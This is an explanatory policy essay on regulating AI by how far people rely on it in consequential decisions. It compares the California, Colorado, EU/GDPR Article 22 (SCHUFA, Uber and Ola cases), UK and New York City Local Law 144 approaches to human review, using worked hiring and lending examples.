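# Regulating AI by how far people rely on it rather than by what it can do

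## Two ways to decide which uses of AI a law covers

Some laws on artificial intelligence apply because of what a system can do, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose. Others apply only when a system makes a decision that a person would otherwise make, or strongly influences that decision. New York City, California, Colorado and the European Union all have rules of this second kind, which depend on how far people rely on a system. Most of these rules concern consequential decisions, meaning decisions about a person's access to something important, such as a job, a loan, a home, insurance or medical care.

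A law's trigger is the condition that makes it apply. A capability trigger is based on what a model can do, or on a proxy for that, such as the computing power used to train it. A reliance trigger is met when an AI system replaces or influences human judgment to a stated degree.

Suppose two offices license the same language model. In one, a clerk uses the model to draft letters and reads each draft before posting it. The other is a lender that feeds it loan applications and sends out refusals based on its answers, without anyone opening the files. A capability trigger treats both offices the same because they use the same model, and most of the duties fall on the developer, the company that built it. Under a reliance trigger, the lender has duties and the letter-writing office has none. Those duties fall mainly on the deployer, the organisation that uses a system on its own customers, workers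 or applicants. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* makes almost exactly this distinction. It covers lending decisions but excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, translate or draft material for human review.

Supporters of capability triggers want scrutiny to begin before a model can do harm. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that tying scrutiny directly to dangerous capabilities would be better than tying it to training compute, but that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it. By then the model may have done serious harm or been stolen. Governments therefore use training compute as a stand-in, which burdens only the few companies that can carry out very large training runs.

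Supporters of reliance triggers point to the people affected by a decision, for whom the size of the model hardly matters. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the Colorado bill, cited people who fail to get housing or a job, or who lose their health care. California's rules govern automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which they define as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), the California Privacy Protection Agency explains that it chose this definition to focus on use without any human involvement, which it regards as higher-risk. Colorado defines ADMT more broadly, to include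 technology that only guides or assists a decision.

The choice also affects how easily anyone can tell whether a law applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, recommends that lawmakers start with a threshold that fits the rule's purpose, then consider when the relevant quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether an outsider can verify it. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts and test for capabilities once the model exists. Reliance arises only when the deployer's staff start using the tool, and it can change while the software stays the same. For example, a loan officer who reads every file in January may be too busy to read any in March.

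Outsiders rarely see any of this. The same report warns that a policy may fail if the regulated firm alone decides whether the policy covers it, and gives New York City as the example. The coverage of capability triggers also shifts over time, though for other reasons. A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that such thresholds do not govern what happens to a model after training.

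### Five degrees of reliance

Reliance comes in degrees, and lawmakers have drawn the line in different places. From narrowest to broadest, the main tests are these:

1. Solely automated: no person takes any real part in the decision. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation has a rule of this type.
2. Replaces or substantially replaces: a person may be present, but nobody with the knowledge and authority to change the result examines the output. The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted this test.
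3. Outweighs every other factor: people decide on several criteria, and the output counts for more than any other single one. This decisive-factor test appears in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, an archive copy of New York City's hiring rules.
4. Substantial factor: the output is an important consideration, though another may weigh more. Colorado's original AI act of 2024 used the phrase.
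5. More than a trivial factor: the output has some real bearing on the decision. The Colorado General Assembly now uses "non-de minimis factor", and requires as well that the output affect the outcome.

Suppose a loan officer scores applicants out of 100, with 30 points for a machine score, 25 for income, 25 for credit history and 20 for savings. The decisive-factor test covers the tool because the machine score outweighs every other factor, even though the other factors total 70 points. If the machine score is worth 20 points and income 35, the decisive-factor test no longer covers the tool, but a substantial-factor test probably does. If the machine score is worth 5 points, only the broadest test covers the tool, and Colorado's version does so only if those 5 points affect the outcome. The tool doesn't replace the officer in any of these cases, provided that the officer really does examine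 the file.

Few offices work from a marking scheme like that one. Most people who use a score could not put a number on the weight they give it, so the middle of the ladder is hard to apply.

Besides the weight an output carries, lawmakers also consider whether it can override a person's conclusion, or whether a person has real power to reject it. New York City's rules include an override test of this kind alongside the decisive-factor test, since they also cover an employer that uses a score to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. California's test also depends on the reviewer's power. Tests of weight and power can give different results, since a reviewer might give great weight to a tool's output while being free to ignore it.

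A broader test covers more tools, and each covered tool requires someone to write notices, keep records, answer applicants' requests and, under some laws, commission an audit. California offers a rough measure of the cost. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) covered output that served as "a key factor" in a human's decision, such as a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. The agency later narrowed the test, and then estimated that 10% of the businesses under the state's privacy law, or 5,233 firms, would have to comply with the rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT). It put their costs at about $448 million over ten years, or some $86,000 a firm. According to an article in the National Law Review, the ADMT rules would cost 83% less than under the previous draft.

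That saving reflects more than the change of test. In the same revision, the California Privacy Protection Agency also removed behavioural advertising and the training of AI systems from the ADMT rules, and it based its 10% figure on what it calls its own "knowledge and expertise". It is still clear enough that narrower rules cost less. The agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* also estimates the cost of a stricter alternative, which would have put more firms under the ADMT rules and under separate rules on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, at $19.6 billion over ten years, compared with $4.8 billion for the package the agency adopted.

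The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) objected that even the revised definition was too broad and argued that it should focus on high-risk tools that operate without human oversight.

Narrow tests also cause problems, but for different people. If a tool scores thousands of applicants for a reviewer who nearly always agrees with it, a narrow test may not cover the tool, and the applicants get none of the notices or appeals that the law provides. Narrow tests can also be harder to enforce. To show that a score outweighed every other factor, an investigator has to reconstruct how people in the office really decided. Showing that the score had some bearing on the result is usually much easier.

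### When the law applies, and what it then requires

A reliance trigger determines when a law applies, whereas a human-oversight duty is something the law then requires of the deployers it covers. The two are easy to confuse because both concern people who review machine output, and lawmakers describe those people in similar words.

Suppose a letting company uses a tool to score prospective tenants, and a reviewer checks each score before the company decides. California's definition of human involvement, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the score, consider it along with the rest of the file, and have the authority to change the result. If the reviewer meets all three conditions before each decision, the tool is not automated decision-making technology (ADMT) under the definition, and the company doesn't have to give applicants an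 ADMT notice or a chance to opt out. The National Law Review calls this the "human involvement" exception.

Now suppose the company lets the tool decide and has the same employee hear appeals. California's rules then cover the tool. Having an employee hear appeals exempts the company only from offering an opt-out, so the company must still give notice and explain the decision to applicants who ask.

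Colorado's act covers the tool even if a person reviews its output, as long as the score is more than a trivial factor and affects who gets the flat. If a rejected applicant requests human review, the company must provide it "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available and not default to the system's output. An employee with these skills can therefore keep the company outside California's ADMT rules, but in Colorado can only help it comply.

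If human review exempts a tool from the law, a company saves money by arranging the least review that qualifies. The danger is nominal sign-off, in which the reviewer has the formal power to reject an output but lacks the time, information or incentive to do so. Meaningful review costs more because it requires a person with the authority, training, information and time to reach a different result. A company under an oversight duty may also be tempted to skimp on review, but the law still covers it if it does, and the applicant still has a right to complain.

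*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) separates laws that require a human in an algorithmic decision from laws that only encourage one. One form of encouragement it lists is regulatory arbitrage, in which a firm arranges its affairs to fall under a lighter rule. California's human-involvement exception gives firms an opportunity to do this. The paper argues that regulators "often deploy humans sloppily", adding a person without working out what that person is there to do, and that lawmakers should regulate the person and the machine together as one system. It takes no position on whether people or algorithms should decide.

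### A hiring example

This section compares the laws using one example. A firm advertises a job and receives 500 applications. A tool scores all of them and shows a recruiter the top 50, with their scores. The recruiter spends two minutes on each and invites 10 people to interview, all from the tool's top 12. The recruiter could open any of the other 450 applications but never does.

At two minutes each, the firm can read 50 files in an hour and 40 minutes, while all 500 would take more than 16 hours. Large employers can receive far more applications. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, said it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in a single year, in a comment to the city on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's web page for its hiring rules. Spending two minutes on each application would take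 about 12,300 hours, or roughly six people reading full time for a year. The hospital said it could not process the applications effectively without data analytics.

How much the recruiter relied on the tool depends on which of its outputs one counts. A common measure is the override rate, the share of a system's outputs that human reviewers reject or change. The rate is 80% if the 50 names count as recommendations, because the recruiter turned down 40 of them, but zero if the 450 low scores count as rejections, because the recruiter overturned none.

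The 10 invitations also don't show how far the recruiter relied on the scores. A recruiter who just followed the scores would pick from the top of the list, but so would a careful recruiter with a good tool who read each file and independently agreed with the ranking. Telling them apart would require knowing whom the recruiter would have invited with the scores hidden. The recruiter never opened the files of 450 applicants, so there is no human judgment of them to compare with the tool's scores.

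## Europe's rule on solely automated decisions and the SCHUFA credit score

Europe's rule on automated decisions goes back to a French data protection law of January 1978, which covered decisions that involve judging a person's behaviour. The law barred courts from giving any weight to a computer-generated profile in such decisions. Public authorities and private firms could use a profile as long as it was not the only basis for their decision.

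European lawmakers later adopted the limit for firms and authorities in the Data Protection Directive of 1995. Every member state had to give people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and rest solely on an automated evaluation of, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced that rule in May 2018 and applies directly in every member state. It covers automated processing of personal data whether or not the system evaluates someone's character or conduct, and it adds a right to human intervention. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, more than 45 years after the French law.

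### The conditions and the exceptions

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the credit agency in the case, the Court of Justice of the European Union read this as three conditions that must all be met. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

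The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court read the word broadly and pointed to the regulation's preamble, which gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment "without any human intervention". On this reading, a decision need not be a formal act, and a calculation can be enough if it seriously affects the person.

"Solely" is easy to apply when no person takes part in a decision. Under joint guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a system's refusals would still count as solely automated if a clerk clicked "confirm" on every one without opening the file. An organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than "a token gesture", according to the guidelines, which the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), quotes in *Meaningful Human Intervention*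 (2025). Even the narrowest reliance trigger therefore depends on how well a person reviews the decisions.

A legal effect changes someone's rights, for example when a public agency stops a benefit. In the joint guidelines, similarly significant effects include refusals of credit or employment. Ordinary targeted advertising usually isn't significant enough to qualify.

The Court described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. An organisation may make solely automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When a decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, put their case and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.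 Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

People subject to such a decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The claimants in the SCHUFA, Uber and Ola cases wanted this information, and the courts had to determine whether Article 22 applied before deciding whether the claimants were entitled to it.

### The SCHUFA judgment

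SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. It groups people with similar characteristics and predicts that each person will behave as others in the group have. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its customers, who made the actual decisions about contracts.

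OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

The Court held that producing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the lender that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. It rejected SCHUFA's argument that a score is only a number and that Article 22 could apply only to the bank, which is free to lend to someone with a bad score. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore affected applicants significantly, and SCHUFA produced it by purely automated means, so the Court found that all the conditions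 of Article 22 were met.

The Court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. OQ could not then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision. She could ask the bank, but a bank generally does not know how the agency weighs the data. The judges called this a gap in legal protection and saw a risk that firms would get round Article 22, which a lender could do by buying its scores from another company.

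An explanation is of little use if the agency can still withhold key details as trade secrets, as SCHUFA had. The Court addressed this in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the person's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

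### How strong is "strongly"?

The Court set no threshold for how heavily a lender must rely on the score. Its judgment describes that reliance in at least three ways: the lender "draws strongly" on the score, the score "plays a determining role", and a bad score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". A lender could easily fit one description and not another, since a factor can weigh heavily without determining the result. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a website about constitutional law, points out that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. Because a bad score almost always led to refusal on those facts, the Court did not need to say how much reliance counts as strong.

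A bank's refusal rate cannot show how far it relied on a credit score, just as the ten interview invitations could not show how far the recruiter had relied on the hiring tool. Suppose three banks each receive 100 applications from people with low SCHUFA scores. The first bank automatically refuses 98. At the second, loan officers also look at income and savings, and they refuse 70. At the third, officers read every file carefully and refuse 98, because people with low scores often have unpaid bills and little in savings. The first bank clearly fits the judgment, and the second may or may not. The third has the same refusal rate as the first, even though its officers may have relied on the score very little.

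SCHUFA would sell all three banks the same score, but its calculation would be an automated decision about the first bank's applicants and perhaps not about the third's. The lawyers Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, take the ruling to cover a credit agency when lenders "rely heavily" on its scores. The agency's duties then depend on how other companies use its scores. It could require lenders by contract to weigh other evidence, but it would have little means of checking that they do.

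An agency that makes automated decisions needs one of the exceptions, and none clearly applies. OQ had no contract with SCHUFA, although Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", which could arguably mean the bank. Consent must be freely given, and someone who needs a loan cannot easily refuse. German law regulates the use of credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it authorised anyone to produce them. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

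The SCHUFA judgment moves Article 22 some way from the narrowest test, which covers only solely automated decisions, towards the decisive-factor test, at least where one company scores people and another deals with them. The score can count as a solely automated decision even if a bank employee signs every refusal. Under California's human-involvement exception, by contrast, whether the rules applied would depend largely on that employee's part in the decision.

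### Drivers for Uber and Ola

On 4 April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one case, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, drivers who had worked in the United Kingdom wanted to know how Uber's software matched them with passengers, set fares in advance and calculated their average ratings. WageIndicator also reports that the Ola drivers asked about ride allocation, an "earning profile" and a "fraud probability score".

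Nobody at either company chooses a driver for each passenger, so the main question for the court was whether these decisions affected drivers significantly. The software that assigns rides and sets fares largely determines what a driver earns, though a single ride matters little. The court found that several systems, including those for assigning rides, setting prices and scoring fraud risk, made automated decisions.

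A separate case against Uber concerned the meaning of "solely". Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud. It said that software only flagged suspicious activity, and that employees on a risk team in Krakow reviewed the cases and made the decisions. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal was not satisfied that the team's review was more than a "purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator. After a first warning and a temporary block, the team was supposed to be able to hear from the driver before making a final decision. But the court had no examples or figures of cases in which the team had contacted a driver and then decided on the basis of the conversation, and this weighed against Uber.

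Uber could describe its review procedure and say who carried it out, but it had much less evidence that the procedure had ever changed the outcome for a driver. A company whose reviewers really decide should be able to prove it easily, for example with notes of calls or a count of the accounts that reviewers restored.

The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court found Uber had wrongly refused three drivers' requests, but that the evidence did not show this for a fourth. The court also ruled that Uber could not use trade secrecy to withhold information needed to explain algorithmic decisions, according to *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, a record kept by Eurofound, the EU's agency for living and working conditions. In October 2023 the drivers won a further ruling that Uber had failed to comply.

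The Amsterdam judges looked at what the reviewers did, whereas in SCHUFA the Court of Justice did not examine what the bank's staff did, because it treated the score itself as the decision. A company that both scores people and decides about them can therefore still avoid Article 22 through human review, but it must prove that the review is real.

### What makes human review meaningful

The AP published its document in March 2025 as a consultation draft and planned to release a revised version later that year. It is advice for organisations that want people, not just algorithms, to make their decisions. The AP stresses that the advice is not a checklist.

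Much of the AP's advice concerns what reviewers know. They should be able to consider circumstances that the algorithm misses. In one example, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer quickly notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. If reviewers can't take such circumstances into account, the decision may still count as solely automated. Reviewers should also understand in general terms how the algorithm reaches its results and how often it is wrong. If one person can't know both the subject and the software, the AP suggests using a team.

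Reviewers also need enough time. The AP sets no minimum because the right amount depends on the decision, but it treats daily quotas as a warning sign. It cites research on content moderators at a large social network, who typically had a few seconds for each post that an algorithm had flagged. The researchers concluded that the network employed them partly to suggest human agency where there was very little.

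Formal authority to overrule a system is not enough if using it is difficult or risky. Staff at Polish employment offices received a handbook warning that the computer system recorded every change they made. They rarely overrode the algorithm's result because they feared punishment. In another example, a manager sees at once that a performance alert names the wrong employee, but nobody has ever explained how to correct the system.

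The design of the screen can also influence reviewers. If a label such as "potential fraudster" appears first, it changes how they read everything after it, and a red risk score can have a similar effect. In this context, the AP mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

The AP's suggestions for testing reviewers are probably the most useful part of the document. An organisation can track the override rate, which the AP regards as a starting point for further investigation. It can plant false outputs and see whether reviewers catch them. It can have reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's answer, then compare the two. It can also add randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select to the cases under review. The last two methods would help show how far the recruiter in the hiring example relied on the scores. The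 AP warns that monitoring can make reviewers feel watched and less willing to disagree with the algorithm.

The AP's factors are easier to use when setting up a review process than when judging one, because the AP does not say how to weigh them against each other. If a reviewer has full authority and good training but only thirty seconds per file, the decision could count as solely automated or not.

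Britain put the idea into statute with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in the version of the GDPR that Britain kept after leaving the EU. Under the new provisions, which took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came about through profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Before the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, had told organisations in guidance that reviewers must interpret and weigh the system's recommendation, take other factors into account, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

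British law has changed the consequences of making a solely automated decision more than the definition of one. Article 22 bans these decisions unless an exception applies. British law now generally permits them, provided that the organisation informs people about the decision and lets them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The ban with exceptions still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. A British lender that had no suitable exception under the old rule no longer needs to involve a person in each decision, but it still needs someone to handle complaints.

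### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is reconsidering Article 22 as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement of when organisations may make them. It also wanted to settle a dispute about the contract exception by specifying that an automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

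National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the European Union, have accepted only part of this. The digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure from an early Council text. But the point about contracts survived in the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June. Its preamble again describes Article 22 as a right, and explains that an organisation may automate a decision under the contract exception even if a human could also take it. Where several automated methods would work equally well, the organisation should use the least intrusive one.

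The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that the European Parliament should have its own position in February. Negotiations between the two cannot start before then, and Article 22 applies unchanged for now. Parliament has many proposed amendments to consider, and the privacy group noyb's *Ranking* covers more than 1,000 of them on the GDPR and online privacy. In November, a coalition that includes the French human rights league LDH was still urging lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification, in *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

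### The 450 unopened files

In the hiring example, nobody opened the files of the 450 applicants outside the tool's top 50. If the firm is in the EU, its rejection of those applicants is very probably a solely automated decision, because no person considered them and losing the chance of a job is a significant effect.

The firm could argue that people were involved, because somebody chose the tool and set the cut-off at 50, and the recruiter could have opened any file. But choosing a rule is different from considering an applicant, and a power to intervene that nobody uses looks a lot like the symbolic review in the Uber case. The firm might also argue that the ranking was only preparation, and that the decision came when the recruiter picked ten people to interview. The Court of Justice rejected a similar argument about credit scores, and it is even weaker here because nobody took any further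 step in the 450 cases. If an outside vendor runs the tool, then under the SCHUFA judgment the vendor may also have made an automated decision.

The firm would then need an exception. Consent is doubtful, since applicants who want the job can hardly refuse. The contract exception applies only if automation is necessary. The joint guidelines give the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applications, which may need automated sifting to draw up a shortlist. This firm has 500, few enough for one recruiter to read in a few days, so it would struggle to show that automation is necessary. The New York hospital system, with its hundreds of thousands of applications, would have a much stronger case. The Council's June text would help the smaller firm, because the exception could apply even if a recruiter could have read the files.

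The case of the 40 people whom the recruiter rejected after looking at their files is less clear. The recruiter had the power to invite any of them and spent some time on each. But the recruiter could see the scores, had only two minutes per person, and rejected all 38 applicants ranked below twelfth place. A regulator following the AP's approach would ask whether the recruiter understood the scores and looked for anything the tool might have missed. The firm's best evidence would be notes on the two applicants in the top 12 who were not interviewed, since they are the only ones for whom the recruiter visibly departed from the ranking.

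The firm could follow the AP's suggestion and add 20 random files from the bottom 450 to the recruiter's pile. Reviewing them would take 40 minutes and might reveal that the tool was discarding good candidates. But a person would still not have considered the other 430 applications.

In Britain the firm could reject all 450 automatically without an exception, as long as the tool did not use sensitive data. It would have to tell them about the decision and give them a way to obtain human intervention. If all 450 asked for it, the recruiter would need 15 hours to read their files at two minutes each.

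## New York City's hiring-tool law and its decisive-factor test

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 prohibits an employer or employment agency from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The city passed the law in late 2021, delayed it twice while writing the rules, and put those rules into effect on 5 July 2023. According to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, no other jurisdiction had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

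### The audit and the notice

A bias audit compares how often a tool favours people of different sexes and races. Suppose 260 men and 240 women apply for the job in the hiring example, and 30 men and 20 women reach the tool's top 50. The selection rate is 11.5% for men and 8.3% for women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.72. If a tool only scores people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires these ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Hispanic women.

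Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a hiring tool's impact ratios but sets no minimum. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, calls for a closer look. One worked example in the city's rules is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" and has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that ratio and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might well be breaking other laws.

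Employers must notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool, but a statement on the employer's website is enough. The notice has to explain how to request a different selection process, if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

Wright and colleagues put the penalties at $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Employers bear all of these duties, even though most lease their tools from vendors.

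### From "substantially assist" to three situations

The law covers software whose output, such as a score or recommendation, an employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", in the statutory words that Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* quotes. In ordinary English, a score that a recruiter consults for every applicant would probably count as substantial assistance. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined the phrase more narrowly. Its rules cover a tool in only three situations:

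1. The employer relies "solely on a simplified output", such as a score or ranking, and considers nothing else. A firm that automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60 is in this situation.
2. The employer uses several criteria, and the output is "weighted more than any other criterion in the set". This is the decisive-factor test. A tie for the heaviest weight doesn't meet it.
3. The employer uses the output "to overrule conclusions derived from other factors including human decision-making". This is the override test. A firm meets it if an interviewer recommends an applicant and the firm then turns the applicant down because of a low score.

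The override test can cover a tool that counts for little in the total score. A firm might give a tool's score only 10% of the total but refuse to hire anyone who scores below 30, whatever the interviewers think. But the test applies only if the score overrules another conclusion, and a recruiter who sees the score before forming an opinion may end up agreeing with it.

### The deletion of "or modify"

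The override test was originally broader. The department's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), published that September, covered outputs that "overrule or modify" other conclusions. If a manager ranks an applicant first and a poor score moves the applicant down to third, the score has modified the manager's conclusion, but it is much harder to argue that the score has overruled that conclusion.

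The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) asked the department to delete the whole override test, or at least the words "or modify". In December the department deleted those two words, saying it wanted a "focused" definition. In its next letter, which appears in the department's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), the Chamber proposed removing the decisive-factor test as well, so that the law would cover only employers that relied solely on the tool. The payroll company ADP had welcomed the first draft because it kept supplementary uses of machine learning outside the law.

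Most speakers at a January 2023 hearing opposed the deletion, JD Supra reports. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2023), a civil rights group, called it "a loophole that could swallow the law" because employers could label outputs as recommendations and have people rubber-stamp them. The group had already objected to the decisive-factor test in earlier comments (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2022). It pointed out that a tool with 40% of the weight might be exempt if another factor had as much, while a tool with 15% would be covered if every other factor had less. The group wanted the law to cover any tool whose output was "an important or significant factor".

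Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, predicted in the same set of comments that employers would describe every decision as holistic, with no factor counting most. It expected violations to be hard to uncover and even harder to prove. BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms, wrote that employers very rarely use tools in any of the three ways. Interview software, for example, may show a personality score on the same screen as the applicant's profile, so the employer can always point to something else the recruiter could have considered. BABL AI would presumably gain customers from a broader law, but its description of the software is easy to check.

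In the final rules of April 2023, the department kept the narrower override test but broadened the technical half of the definition. It dropped the requirement that makers refine their software through cross-validation or with training and testing data. More kinds of software could therefore qualify, but only if employers used them in one of the same three ways.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

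Wright and colleagues looked for the audits and notices about four months after the rules took effect. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list mostly of organisations that had hired recent Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched these employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed profiles as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

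The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Some of the employers had no vacancies in the city at the time, but among the 267 that did, only 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices, no more than about 5% in either case. Only 11 employers in the full sample had posted both documents.

The researchers could not say whether any particular employer among the about 95% without a posted audit was breaking the law. Such an employer might not use a hiring tool of this kind at all, or might use one in a way that the three tests don't cover. It might never have heard of the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have decided to keep a bad result to itself. Some employers may have sent their notices by email or posted documents where the students couldn't find them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot treat a missing audit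 as a violation because they don't know whether the law applies.

The researchers also emailed the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The replies don't show how many of the 23 used no hiring software and how many used it but considered it too minor a factor. One company said that it used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for jobs in New York City. Other employers seemed confused about the test. Some said online that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough to exempt them from the law, and one posted an audit with a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

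The sample leans towards professional jobs, and the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. Later research found more audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in all. Nobody knows how many there should have been, but 116 seems low for a city of New York's size.

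The published results looked surprisingly good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers may have withheld worse results. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A poor ratio could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, which could cost an employer far more than the fines under Local Law 144. Employers therefore have a reason to avoid being covered by the law even if the audit itself is cheap, so a broader test would not by itself have led every employer to produce one.

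### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

In December 2025, the office of New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of how the DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

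The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. These cases are only potential violations because an employer could still argue that its tool fell outside the three tests. The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Wright and colleagues could not classify such employers.

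DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department also has more money and staff, and has become more aggressive in general under Commissioner Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. Better enforcement should catch employers that plainly rely on a tool and ignore the law, but it will help less with an employer that has arranged its criteria so that the tool never carries the most weight.

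Local Law 25, the New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. Neither this study nor the tougher enforcement changes the three tests.

### How a 33% weight can decide most outcomes

Suppose a firm ranks job applicants by combining three scores out of 100, with a machine score weighted at 33% and ratings by a recruiter and a manager weighted at 33.5% each. The decisive-factor test does not cover the tool, because the machine score has the smallest weight. But if the recruiter and the manager give everyone between 70 and 74, while the machine scores range from 20 to 95, the machine score largely determines the ranking.

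| Criterion | Weight | Range of scores | Largest possible effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine score | 33% | 20 to 95 | 24.75 points |
| Recruiter's rating | 33.5% | 70 to 74 | 1.34 points |
| Manager's rating | 33.5% | 70 to 74 | 1.34 points |

An applicant might score 80 from the machine and 70 from each of the two people, for a total of 73.3. A rival scores 60 from the machine and 74 from each person, the highest rating either of them gives, for a total of 69.4. The first applicant wins even though both people preferred the rival.

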